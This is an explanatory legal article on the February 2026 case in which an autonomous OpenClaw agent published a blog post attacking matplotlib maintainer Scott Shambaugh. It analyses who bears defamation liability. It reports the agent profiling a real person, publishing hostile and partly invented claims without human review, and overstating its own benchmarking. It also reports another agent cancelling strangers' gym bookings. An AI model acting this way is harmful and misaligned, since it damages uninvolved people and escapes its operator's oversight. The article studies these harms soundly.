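# Who Answers When an Autonomous AI Agent Publishes Harmful Content About a Real Person

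## The February 2026 attack on a software maintainer, and who stands behind an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through its own tools and accounts, often over many steps and without a person checking each one. It may send email, submit code or publish a web page. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking the character of Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer in Denver. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. He helps decide what code enters the project and had turned down a change that the agent proposed. The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously six days later and denied having read the post before it went online.

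Several people and companies contributed to that post, but none of them wrote it in the ordinary sense. The case is small, and Shambaugh came out of it fairly well. But it is unusually well documented, and most of the arguments about who should answer for an agent's words apply to it.

### The request, the attack and the apology

People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month, according to Shambaugh (2026) in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts with that title. The project keeps its code on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change by submitting a pull request, which a maintainer then accepts or closes. The agent, which ran on software called OpenClaw, had a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun. Its pull request replaced a function for stacking arrays of numbers with a faster equivalent in three files. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a log on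 the agent's blog, reported that the change cut the operation's time by 36 per cent in the agent's own benchmark, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

Accounts differ by a day on when Shambaugh rejected the agent's pull request. NDTV's *AI bot tries to publicly shame developer after its code gets rejected* says the agent submitted the request on Tuesday 10 February, and The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) says Shambaugh rejected it the same day. Mossdorf's *WTF*, an article for the German site Heise, puts the rejection on Wednesday. Tuesday looks right, because it fits two things Shambaugh later reported. He assembled the account's GitHub activity and found that it ran unbroken for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with the attack appearing eight hours in. He also told WTOP, a Washington radio station, that he woke the morning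 after the rejection to find a reply and a link to the post. Both fit an attack early on Wednesday 11 February, the date in the post's web address. Late evening in Denver is already the next day in Germany, which may explain the discrepancy.

Shambaugh closed the request, explaining that the issue was "intended for human contributors". The matplotlib project requires a human in the loop for new code who can show that they understand the change. The issue was also labelled "Good first issue", which the project uses for easy tasks that let beginners learn how to contribute. Shambaugh had found the possible speed-up himself, and he says he spent longer writing it up for a newcomer than he would have needed to fix it. The agent complained in its log that there had been "no technical review", which was true of the closing message. But the maintainers later discussed the change, judged the gain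 too fragile and too dependent on the machine, and would have rejected the code from anyone.

The agent published its reply on its own website under the title *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*. It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions and found that he had made the same kind of performance improvement himself. It accused him of hypocrisy because his 25 per cent speed-up had been accepted while its own 36 per cent speed-up was rejected. It claimed that he had felt threatened and was protecting "his little fiefdom", writing, "It's insecurity, plain and simple." It also called the rejection discrimination. By Shambaugh's account, it searched the wider internet for his personal information, used what it found to argue that he was "better than this", and presented invented details as fact. Whether any of this amounts to defamation is a separate question, since much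 of it is speculation about what he was thinking.

The agent then went back to the closed pull request and posted a link to the article, addressing Shambaugh by his username. Its comment, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced in a blog entry about the case, also said "Judge the code, not the coder". The next steps listed in the agent's log included watching whether Shambaugh would respond and documenting future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

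The agent apologised within hours. It said it had been "inappropriate and personal", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *The Scott Shambaugh situation clarifies how dumb we are acting* (2026). But the original attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about it.

Shambaugh published his own account on Thursday 12 February. He described himself as the target of an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". The phrase is security jargon, but it is accurate enough, because code that gets into matplotlib reaches a very large number of computers and the post was an attempt to shame the person who decides what gets in. He said he could handle a blog post, but he was more bothered by what later readers might make of it. A person who found the attack by searching for his name would probably be puzzled and ask him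 about it, but an employer's chatbot reviewing his job application might treat it as information about him.

He also says he was about as well prepared as a target could be. He had experimented with similar agents and recognised that this was one, so he did not have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger meant him physical harm. He had already removed his personal details from data brokers' files and frozen his credit reports, and he had time to write a rebuttal the same day. Even so, he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog and readers had not seen the GitHub thread. This is his impression rather than a survey result, but it suggests that the post persuaded some readers, as a human-written attack would have.

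### How the agent worked

A language model on its own only produces text. OpenClaw made this one an agent. Willison (2026) defines OpenClaw as an open-source tool that runs on the user's own device and connects to messaging services. The United Nations University guide *Multi-User OpenClaw* (2026) describes it as a process that keeps running in the background and can browse the web, send messages and write code on a schedule while its owner sleeps.

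Such a program runs in a loop. It sends the model text containing standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions and whatever has just happened, such as a new comment on GitHub. If the model's reply contains a command, the program runs it on the machine and sends the output back to the model, which can then write another command based on the result. The loop ends when the model replies without a command.

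The operator relied on cron, the standard scheduler on Unix-like computers, to start the agent's loop. In the account that Shambaugh reprinted in his fourth post, the operator describes telling the agent to set up and manage its own scheduled reminders for nearly everything: checking for mentions, finding projects, copying their code, opening pull requests, and answering comments. So no human had to be at a keyboard when Shambaugh closed the pull request. The agent would read the rejection as new text at a later check.

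The agent used GitHub's command-line tool, which lets users type commands instead of clicking through the website. The log it published afterwards lists commands that fetched Shambaugh's public profile, searched matplotlib for everything he had written there, and retrieved the details of the closed request. A conscientious contributor might run the same queries to learn how a project works, so they would not look like the start of an attack.

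Publishing took even less effort. The operator had told the agent early on to build a website and to "blog frequently" about its work. The site sat on GitHub Pages, a service that turns a folder of files on GitHub into a public website. To publish, the agent saved the article in the folder for posts and uploaded the change, as it did for its routine diary entries. It then used one more command to post the link under the pull request. The obstacles listed in the log are all clerical, and none involves permission. The agent had to spell out the full path to the GitHub tool, and to delete and repost its comment because the first link was wrong. It was also unsure which of two folders the article belonged in.

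The operator said they wanted the agent to have a blog so they could "just read what it was doing" and not have to deal with its messages. This meant the operator supervised the agent through a public website, where anyone could read what it wrote before the one person responsible for it had a chance to look.

The diary format may also have contributed to the result. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* describes templates for the agent's posts, with blanks for the day's topic, its "key insight" and how this had changed the agent's thinking. It looked to Gizmodo's writer as if the agent had been instructed to write elaborate first-person accounts even of days when nothing interesting had happened. An agent with such instructions was likely to write about a rejection. The file that set the agent's character is the most informative document on the tone it would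 take.

### The soul document

OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a plain-text file called SOUL.md. The agent starts each session with no memory of the last one, so it reads this file and others to find out who it is supposed to be. OpenClaw's default version contains the line "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone", and its "Core Truths" include being genuinely helpful, having opinions and being resourceful before asking for help.

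MJ Rathbun's version, which the operator released, is recognisably derived from the original. "You're becoming someone" is now "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!", and opinions are now "strong opinions". A paragraph headed "Don't stand down" includes the advice not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you", and another is headed "Champion Free Speech". The section on restraint, headed "The Only Real Rule", is three short sentences long. The agent must not be "an asshole" or leak anything private, and everything else is "fair game".

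With hindsight, it is easy to see signs of the attack in these lines, and Shambaugh does, but he was more struck by how ordinary the file is. It describes a brash colleague in plain English and includes an instruction not to be nasty. People who want a model to misbehave usually have to jailbreak it, which means getting around its safety training with tricks such as layered role-play or strings of odd characters, and the file contains none of these. Nobody reading it beforehand would have confidently predicted an attack on a named volunteer, though a careful reader might well have worried about letting an agent with that character publish a blog without review.

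It is unclear who wrote the file. The default text invites the agent to change it ("This file is yours to evolve"), and MJ Rathbun's copy keeps that invitation, along with a request to tell the user about any change. The operator could not say when the lines about not standing down and free speech were added. Early on, the operator had connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where it may have picked up ideas. Shambaugh suggests that either the operator wrote the document more or less as it stands, in which case the attack was a predictable result of carelessness, or the agent gradually rewrote it into something more combative. The misspellings ("Your a", "ammendment") suggest that a person wrote at least some lines, while others read like a model's prose. Shambaugh suspects a mixture, which seems sensible. The two possibilities differ less in terms of blame than they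 may appear to, because an operator who lets a program rewrite its own instructions without checking them has also made a choice.

### The operator's account

The operator presented the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could be useful to scientific software projects. The operator told it to find bugs, fix them and open pull requests, and deliberately gave it little day-to-day guidance. Most messages were a few words long ("what code did you fix?", "any blog updates?"), and when the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me".

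The operator denied telling the agent to go after Shambaugh's profile, telling it what to say, or reviewing the post before it appeared. The second denial, as posted, lacks the word "not" and reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context makes a typo by far the most likely explanation. When the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator replied only "you should act more professional".

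This account comes from the anonymous operator, who has an interest in looking uninvolved, and the only records to check it against are of what the agent did on GitHub. Shambaugh thinks it more likely than not that the agent acted without direction, though he does not rule out that the operator was behind the attack. Even if the whole account is true, the operator gave a program the means to publish, told it to stop asking questions, and left it running for six days after learning that it had attacked a stranger. The operator never explained those six days. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

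The agent ran on a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the operator's real one, and had its own accounts with no access to the operator's. These precautions were good practice and kept the operator's personal data safe from a misbehaving agent, but nothing comparable protected the people the agent might write about.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. By the time he published his fourth post, the account had been inactive on GitHub for about a day.

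### Four parties who might answer

In the same week, the technology site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed several quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. His blog blocks AI programs from reading it, and he guessed that someone had asked a chatbot for quotes and that it had made them up when it could not load the page. Ars Technica admitted that AI had produced the quotes and retracted the article, and its reporter apologised and took responsibility. More than 1,300 readers commented on the site's statement, and Shambaugh remarks that they understood whom to be unhappy with. In both incidents, false AI-generated words about a real person were published, but this time a named reporter and a publication with a reputation to lose were accountable for them.

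MJ Rathbun had nothing of the kind behind it, and formal descriptions of the case show the gap. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists OpenClaw and Moltbook as the alleged developers in its entry on the case, *Incident 1373*. It lists both an unknown person and MJ Rathbun as deployers, which makes the agent its own deployer. The systems allegedly implicated include an "unknown large language model", GitHub and matplotlib, a charting library that took no action. The list can be reduced to four parties that are arguably responsible.

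The operator is the obvious candidate, having chosen the task, supplied the accounts, written or tolerated the soul document and been able to stop the agent at any time. *The Scott Shambaugh situation clarifies how dumb we are acting*, which appeared before the operator had surfaced, objects to any wording that leaves this person out. It argues that a headline about bots bullying humans should have been about a "Software Engineer Responsible for Bullying, Due to Irresponsible Use of AI".

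In a GitHub comment posted under its own account, the agent argued that "the operator is responsible" was too simple. It wrote that a human subordinate can be retrained or dismissed, and asked what an operator could do to an autonomous agent "beyond adding a system prompt note". Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised against relying on it, since the agent also claimed in it to have deployed itself. But an operator can switch an agent off, and this one did eventually stop posting. The real difficulty with holding the operator answerable is practical, because nobody could identify this agent's operator.

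The model provider is the company whose language model wrote the sentences about fiefdoms and insecurity. Shambaugh believes that ChatGPT or Claude would refuse to write such a piece if someone asked for it through their ordinary websites. If he is right, providers can do something about it. In this case, it isn't possible to say which provider was involved, because the operator switched between several models from several companies. Each company would have seen at most a fragment of what the agent was doing, such as some code or a request to draft a blog post, whether or not the operator intended this. Some agents use models that people download and run themselves, in which case no company sees anything.

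The developers of OpenClaw, the agent software, are another party. They wrote the loop that let a model write and publish the post without approval, and a default personality file that encourages the agent to have opinions and to rewrite the file. But OpenClaw is free, open-source software that had already spread to hundreds of thousands of personal computers. Its developers cannot turn off other people's copies, and anyone can remove its safeguards. They get less attention than the other three parties in most discussions of liability, perhaps because there is often no company to sue.

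The last party is the host, the site where the words appear. In this case GitHub alone hosted the agent's account, the thread with the comment and the website with the article. Like the operator, and unlike the model providers or OpenClaw's developers, it could have taken the post down without anyone else's help. But the person an agent attacks may not want the evidence to disappear. Shambaugh asked GitHub to leave the account up so that there would be a public record of what had happened.

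A company that trains a model, builds an agent on it and runs the agent on its own servers fills several of these four roles at once, which makes a complaint against it simpler. MJ Rathbun is close to the opposite extreme, with an anonymous operator, free software and a changing set of models.

Agents with their own accounts multiplied quickly in 2026. Moltbook opened in the weeks before the attack, and *Agents Unleashed* reports that OpenClaw users directed more than a million agents to sign up within its first week. However, an early Tsinghua University study, which Shambaugh cites, estimated that people posing as bots produced 54 per cent of the activity there. By April, 363,000 GitHub users had bookmarked (or "starred") OpenClaw, according to UNU. In August, Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent telling its user that it had found a way to cancel other people's reservations on an Australian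 gym's booking site. The agent said it had tried this on the person at the head of the waiting list, which moved the user from fourth place to third.

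## What a defamation claim requires, and what changes when a machine wrote the words

Defamation is the civil wrong of communicating a false and damaging statement about a person to someone else. Shambaugh called MJ Rathbun's post a "defamatory rant", The Decoder wrote that the agent had "defamed" him, and the law firm Bennett Jones, in *When AI Speaks for Itself*, describes the post as "defaming a computer programmer". The AI Incident Database records only that the post "included claims Shambaugh disputed". No court has ruled on it. A claim would be harder to win than the headlines suggest, partly because most of the post is opinion and partly because liability under American law depends on what some person knew or failed to check. By the operator's account, no person had read the post when it went online.

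### The elements of a US claim

According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), a claimant in the United States must prove that a factual statement was untrue and defamatory, that the defendant published it, that the defendant was at fault, and that harm resulted. The statement must also be about the claimant, which is easy to show here because the post's title names Shambaugh.

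Whether words state a fact depends on how an ordinary reader would take them. An Arizona appeal court asked in 2021 whether the words "would reasonably appear to state or imply assertions of objective fact", however the defendant labels them. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) treats this as the threshold question in American libel cases. "In my opinion he stole the money" is a factual claim because it implies a theft, while "He's a petty little man" is not, because no evidence could prove it false.

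The law is less settled when readers know that a source makes mistakes. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whom the blog quotes, points out that people can sue over rumour and gossip even though everyone knows they are unreliable. A Georgia court gave warnings more weight in May 2025, when it rejected the radio host Mark Walters' claim against OpenAI. ChatGPT had invented an embezzlement allegation against Walters, but only one journalist saw it. That journalist had read several warnings about errors and did not believe the allegation. The media law blog Inforrm reports that the court gave three independent reasons: no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the output as fact, Walters had not proved fault, and he had no recoverable damages.

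Publication means communicating the statement to at least one person other than its subject. The standard American definition, from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, covers communication "intentionally or by a negligent act", so a person can publish something without meaning to. The agent put its article on a public website and linked to it in a public thread. Emailing the article only to Shambaugh would not have been publication.

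Fault comes in two main grades. A private person usually has to prove negligence, which means that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. Public officials and public figures have to prove actual malice, the standard the Supreme Court set in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was false. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with spite. Recklessness here is a state of mind, so the defendant must in fact have had serious doubts about the statement's truth, and failing to check is not enough. The claimant must also prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than the usual balance of probabilities.

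This element is the hardest to apply when a machine wrote the words. Bloomberg Government notes that algorithms cannot form the state of mind the law requires, so courts may look instead at how a company designed or deployed its model, and whether it corrected errors after someone reported them. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses a more unusual route to actual malice in activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, which relies on allegedly incriminating statements about Google in its own chatbot's output.

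Financial harm is the easiest to prove. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor that is suing Google over a false AI-generated search result, can point to customers who cancelled. But a private claimant can also recover for humiliation or damage to their reputation, if there is evidence of it.

### England and Germany

English law gives the claimant less to prove about the defendant's conduct. The Defamation Act 2013 requires that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. Inforrm expects that a claimant like Walters would struggle to show this, because the statement had only one reader, who did not believe it. But a claimant who shows serious harm does not have to prove that the statement was false or, in most cases, that the publisher was careless. The defendant has to prove a defence, such as truth, honest opinion or publication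 on a matter of public interest.

UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025) argues that these defences are unlikely to succeed for fabricated AI output, because a non-human AI cannot prove that it believed what it wrote. This reasoning is slightly wrong, because the court would consider the beliefs of the defendant, who would be a person or a company. But the conclusion may still hold for an unsupervised agent. A claimant can defeat the honest opinion defence by showing that the defendant did not hold the opinion, and the public interest defence requires a reasonable belief that publishing was in the public interest. An operator who never read a post had no beliefs about it. That could seriously weaken the operator's defence in an English court, although it would help in an American one.

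German courts apply a general right of personality. According to *The bot that bit back* (2026), an article on Shambaugh's case from the Berlin research institute HIIG, this right protects a person's social identity, meaning the picture other people form of them, as well as the accuracy of individual statements. Damages require fault, but for an injunction the claimant needs to show only an unlawful infringement and a risk that it will continue or recur. Munich's Regional Court granted a temporary injunction of this kind against Google over false AI-generated claims about two publishers, Techdirt reports. Germany probably offers the most convenient remedy of the three countries for someone who mainly wants the words removed, provided there is somebody to serve the order on.

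### Why the agent cannot be the defendant

An agent has no legal personality, so it cannot legally own property, owe a debt or be sued. It has no assets to pay damages with, because anything in an account it controls belongs to someone else. If a court had addressed an injunction to the agent MJ Rathbun, the program would have processed the order like any other text at its next scheduled check.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce set out the English position on liability for AI harms in a Legal Statement on 7 July 2026. The taskforce has the support of the Ministry of Justice, and its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of England's most senior judges (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement's drafters, Lavy, Munden and colleagues, explain in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England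 and Wales* that it deals with harms nobody caused deliberately. The statement does not bind judges, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects them to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

The taskforce concluded that an AI is not a legal person and so cannot be liable for the harm it causes. Nor can anyone be vicariously liable for it. Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for an employee's wrong even when the employer did nothing wrong, but it applies only if the employee is liable, and an AI never is. People often compare an operator to a boss, as the agent itself did when it disputed its operator's responsibility, but the comparison fails in English law for this reason. A claimant has to show what the operator or the company did. There is an exception for certain duties that nobody can delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely, but a person who runs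 a blogging agent owes strangers no such duty.

A Chinese court also found that an AI has no legal personality. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked an AI service about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he produced proof of the error, the AI promised to compensate him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan. According to Sixth Tone, the court held that the AI "does not possess civil subject status" and so could not make a binding promise, and that the developer had not authorised it to make one on the company's behalf. Neither side appealed, according to Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, which dates the judgment to January 2026. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* dates it to 29 December 2025.

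Liang's case was about a promise and a non-existent campus, so it is not a precedent on defamation. But in September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance for AI disputes in general, including those over personality rights. Under this guidance, as Zhao summarises it in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the people and companies that develop, provide or use an AI system are responsible according to what they did, even if a machine generated the content. The court told judges to use ordinary fault as the default test, and to consider how autonomous the system was and how far the parties could foresee and control the risk.

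### Three meanings of "speaker"

People arguing about who "speaks" when an agent publishes something often conflate three questions: who composed the words, who communicated them, and who is legally responsible for them. The answers can differ even when no AI is involved. When a newspaper prints a reader's letter, the reader composed it, the newspaper communicated it, and a court may hold either or both liable.

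In the February case, a language model composed the post, influenced by a character file that the operator wrote or tolerated. The agent's software then communicated it. Rathbun's log lists writing the "scathing blog post" and uploading it as separate steps. GitHub's servers delivered the page to each reader. These facts are fairly clear, but they don't determine who is legally responsible. The agent can be called the author because it composed the post, but it does not follow that the operator is free of liability.

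The taskforce's draft statement distinguished primary publishers, who create defamatory material, from secondary publishers, who pass on other people's. That distinction depended heavily on who composed the material, and the taskforce was unsure whether the creator of an autonomous AI could count as a primary publisher of its output. The final version asks instead whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication. A person is more likely to meet that test, Mishcon de Reya reports, if they review the AI's output by hand before it appears, or deliberately use the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, think the test is easiest to apply to commercial publishers that use AI to write for their own websites. An anonymous hobbyist who sets up a blog for an agent and then doesn't read it doesn't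 clearly fit either situation. As a side effect, the emphasis on review may make people who check what their agents write easier to sue than people who don't.

HIIG distinguishes responsibility for a particular harmful statement from responsibility for creating or operating a system that can produce harmful statements, and argues that the latter may suit cases in which no human decided what the agent would say. This may well be a good direction for reform, but a defamation claim is currently about particular sentences, so a lawyer for Shambaugh would have to select some from the post.

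### The February post, claim by claim

Most of the sentences would not help that lawyer, though a judge might sort some of them differently. "It's insecurity, plain and simple" and the lines about Shambaugh feeling threatened and protecting his "little fiefdom" are guesses about his motives. "Gatekeeping", "prejudice" and "discrimination" are hostile descriptions of a decision he did make. An American court would very probably treat all of these as opinion.

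The charge of hypocrisy is also opinion, but it rests on checkable facts that are mostly true. Shambaugh had made similar performance improvements, he did close the request, and his closing message contained no technical criticism. The agent compared his 25 per cent speed-up with what it called "my 36% speedup", and its log reads as if it had measured the gain itself. But the text of its request, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, takes the number from benchmarks in the issue that the request was meant to resolve. Shambaugh says he wrote that issue and ran the benchmarks. If so, the agent used his own measurement to accuse him of hypocrisy, but a false claim to have done some benchmarking does little to damage anyone else's reputation. The post also claimed that he "hid comments from other bots on the issue". GitHub's records could confirm or refute that, but hiding bot comments is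 routine moderation, so the claim would hardly be defamatory even if it were untrue.

A claimant would have a stronger argument about what the post left out. The post said that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" but, by his account, ignored the context, including matplotlib's rule requiring a human in the loop and its practice of keeping easy issues for beginners. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that an opinion can imply a false statement of fact even when the writer sets out the facts behind it, if those facts are wrong or incomplete. Shambaugh could argue that the post implied he had invented a personal rule to keep out a competitor. That would be false, and damaging to a maintainer, whose job is to judge other people's work fairly. As far as he could tell, most of the agent's supporters had not seen the GitHub thread, which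 is some evidence that the omission changed the post's meaning. The defence would reply that the thread was public and readers could look it up.

Shambaugh also complains that the agent "presented hallucinated details as truth", but he doesn't list them in that passage, and a court would need the exact words. The text he quotes does include one invention, a private thought that the agent attributes to him in quotation marks: "If an AI can do this, what's my value?" Invented quotations can be defamatory, as the Supreme Court accepted in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991). But this one follows the words "Here's what I think actually happened", and few readers would suppose that the agent had access to his thoughts. A made-up fact about his conduct, such as a rejection that never took place, would give him a much stronger case. Any detail of that kind, together with the implied claim about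 a personal rule, is probably his best basis for a suit.

Shambaugh would then have to prove fault, and the standard depends partly on whether he counts as a public figure. He isn't famous, but American law also recognises limited-purpose public figures, people who have stepped into a particular public controversy to influence its outcome. They have to prove actual malice for statements connected with that controversy. Shambaugh might qualify because programmers were already arguing about AI contributions in February, and he was publicly enforcing a rule on the subject for very widely used software. He was also able to get his reply heard, which is one reason courts give for making public figures prove more.

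On the other side, closing a pull request is routine volunteer work. Shambaugh's blog posts and interviews came after the attack, and in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) the Supreme Court refused to let defendants turn someone into a public figure by defaming them. He wrote that such attacks used to be reserved for public figures and that "common people" now get them too. He looks like a private figure as of 11 February, though a court might decide otherwise for later statements about him.

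Winning that argument may not help him much. A court would probably apply the law of Colorado, where he lives, and Colorado is unusual in requiring even private claimants to prove actual malice when the subject is of public concern. Its Supreme Court set that rule in *Walker v. Colorado Springs Sun* (1975). Whether AI agents may contribute to software that millions of people use is very likely a subject of public concern, so Shambaugh would have to show that a defendant knew a statement in the post was false or had serious doubts about it. That would be hard to show of the operator, who admits, in the account that Shambaugh published, to not having reviewed the post. In a state where private claimants need to prove only negligence, the same admission would help him.

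Harm is another weak point, because Shambaugh's rebuttal worked. He wrote that it had held off the damage "for now", and each sympathetic news story makes a loss of reputation harder to prove. Colorado and England both allow only one year for a libel claim, so a claim over the original post would normally have to start by February 2027.

### Harms outside defamation

An agent that told the truth might have done Shambaugh more damage. He asks what would happen if an agent connected a person's reused usernames, found evidence of an affair and demanded $10,000 to keep quiet. The threat would be a crime, but if the agent just published what it had found, defamation law would not help the person, because truth is a defence. Some American states let people sue over the publication of private facts, but this would be of limited use if the agent gathered its material from accounts anyone can view,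 because a court may decide that the facts were already public. The agent that attacked Shambaugh drew the lesson "Research is weaponizable" from the attack, and research can be used this way even when everything published is true.

Persistent hostility causes a similar difficulty. A person could set a hundred agents to post insults about the same maintainer every day, and each insult might be protected opinion. Harassment law fits this better than defamation law because it can treat repeated acts as one course of conduct, as England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 does. But a claimant or prosecutor would still have to connect the agents to a person.

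HIIG is most concerned about slower harm, in which search engines index an attack, journalists repeat it and other AI systems draw on it. The story can then keep shaping a person's image after someone has corrected the individual claims. If an employer's chatbot reported, as Shambaugh fears, that an AI agent once accused him of prejudice, the report would be accurate, so he would probably have no claim over it, even if he lost the job because of it.

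## The view that the operator is the speaker

On this view, an operator who gives a program a blog, an account and a standing instruction to write has decided to publish whatever it produces, even without knowing what the words will be. A radio station makes the same kind of decision when it puts callers on air live.

The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise American common law for judges, took this position in 2006. Its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and treats a malfunction the user did not expect like the failure of any other tool. The law firm Baker Botts starts from a 1979 IBM maxim that a computer can't be accountable and concludes that accountability passes to "those who built, modified, or deployed them".

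An operator also usually has to set up an agent's autonomy. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and were surprised by how seldom they acted unprompted. The agents kept asking their owners for detailed instructions, even one that had been told to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling software was partly responsible, but after fixing it the researchers still saw no self-directed work without explicit instructions. Six agents in a laboratory are too few to establish how every OpenClaw agent behaves. Still, MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to schedule its own reminders and to stop asking questions, and those instructions probably account for much of its independence.

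A practical argument also supports this view. The operator chooses the task and can require approval before anything goes online, which for a hobby blog would take a few minutes a day. Nobody else could prevent the harm with so little effort. Whether the law already makes the operator liable depends on the kind of claim the injured person brings, and on how much it matters, for that kind of claim, what the operator had read.

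### Publishing through a tool

The most direct claim treats the agent as publishing equipment. The claimant must prove that the operator communicated the statement, intentionally or through carelessness, as well as the other elements of defamation.

American judges have had little patience with people who blame their computers. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake. If the computer does not think like a man, the court wrote, "it is man's fault". That computer followed rules a programmer had written, whereas nobody wrote MJ Rathbun's sentences for it. But its operator had told it to build a website and blog frequently, so they plainly meant it to publish something. A court would probably find this enough for publication.

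Whether the operator read the post matters more when the claimant must prove fault. If the test is negligence, not having read it does not help the operator, because that failure may itself be negligent. If the claimant must prove actual malice, it is almost a complete defense, because a person can't have serious doubts about a statement they have never seen.

There is an exception for people who avoid the truth on purpose. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a newspaper whose staff had apparently chosen not to look at evidence that would have undermined their story. The February operator's "you respond, dont ask me" sounds similar, but the newspaper already knew what it planned to allege, while the operator seems to have been avoiding chores and had no particular reason on 10 February to expect a false accusation. The same message would look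 much worse if the agent had attacked someone before.

The operator's position weakened once the post was up. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person who knows that defamatory matter is on display on property they control, and who intentionally and unreasonably fails to remove it, can be liable for its continued publication. In the best-known example, *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), someone had written about a woman on the toilet wall of a California tavern. Her husband telephoned to demand that the words be removed, but the bartender said he was busy, and they were still there later that evening. The appeal court held that a jury could find that the tavern's owners had republished them. MJ Rathbun's operator had more control than the tavern's owners did, because the operator ran both the agent that wrote the post and the site where it appeared.

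The operator advised the agent to be more professional, which shows that they knew something had gone wrong. It doesn't show that they had opened the post, or Shambaugh's rebuttal of 12 February, which would have given them reason to doubt the post. A claimant would most want the operator's browsing records for those six days.

Even good records might not be enough. Most American courts treat a web page as published once, when it first appears, and may be reluctant to count each later day as a new publication. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court found that the newspaper's failure to retract did not prove actual malice, though it left open whether such a failure ever could. Shambaugh himself asked GitHub to keep the account online as a record, so it would be awkward for him to seek damages for the post staying up.

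### Why agency law fits badly

If MJ Rathbun had been a human employee, the operator's failure to read the post would hardly matter. An employer is liable for libels that employees commit in the course of their work, and a court can base that liability on what the employee knew. In *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974), a privacy case with the same fault standard, the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a newspaper's publisher for a reporter's knowing falsehoods, even though there was no evidence that the publisher had known about them.

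Under agency law, a claimant must prove that one person agreed to act on another's behalf and under their control, and that the wrong fell within the scope of that work. A program can't legally agree to anything, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* states that a computer program cannot be an agent. Calling a program an "AI agent" doesn't change this. The result is the same in England, where nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI.

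Extending the doctrine to software would not solve the problem. In *Cantrell*, the court could hold the employer liable because the reporter knew that he was writing falsehoods. Courts do not currently recognise a language model as having a state of mind, so there would be none to attribute to the operator. Ratification, by which a principal adopts an unauthorised act afterwards, would be no easier to establish. It requires an agent who purported to act for the principal and a principal who knows the important facts. The operator's message, "You should act more professional", is also closer to a reprimand than an endorsement.

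The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), uses agency law mainly to diagnose what can go wrong. A human agent often knows more than the principal, has discretion over how to do the job and may not be loyal, and Kolt finds all of these problems in AI agents. He argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and penalties may work poorly on software that acts very fast and on a large scale and whose decisions are hard to interpret. The February case supports his point about incentives. The risk of being fired over a libel gives a hired blogger a reason to check the facts, but MJ Rathbun had no job and so lacked that incentive.

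In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI systems lack intentions, courts should judge them by objective standards, such as what reasonable care would require. Responsibility would fall on the people and companies that make and use the systems. Otherwise, they warn, laws that depend on intention could shield anyone who acts through a machine from liability.

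### Careless instructions and supervision

A negligence claim concerns what the operator did before and after the post. The claimant must show that the operator owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of harm. California law, as quoted in the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 316, makes people responsible for injuries caused by "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property. Running software on a rented or borrowed machine fits the idea of managing property fairly well.

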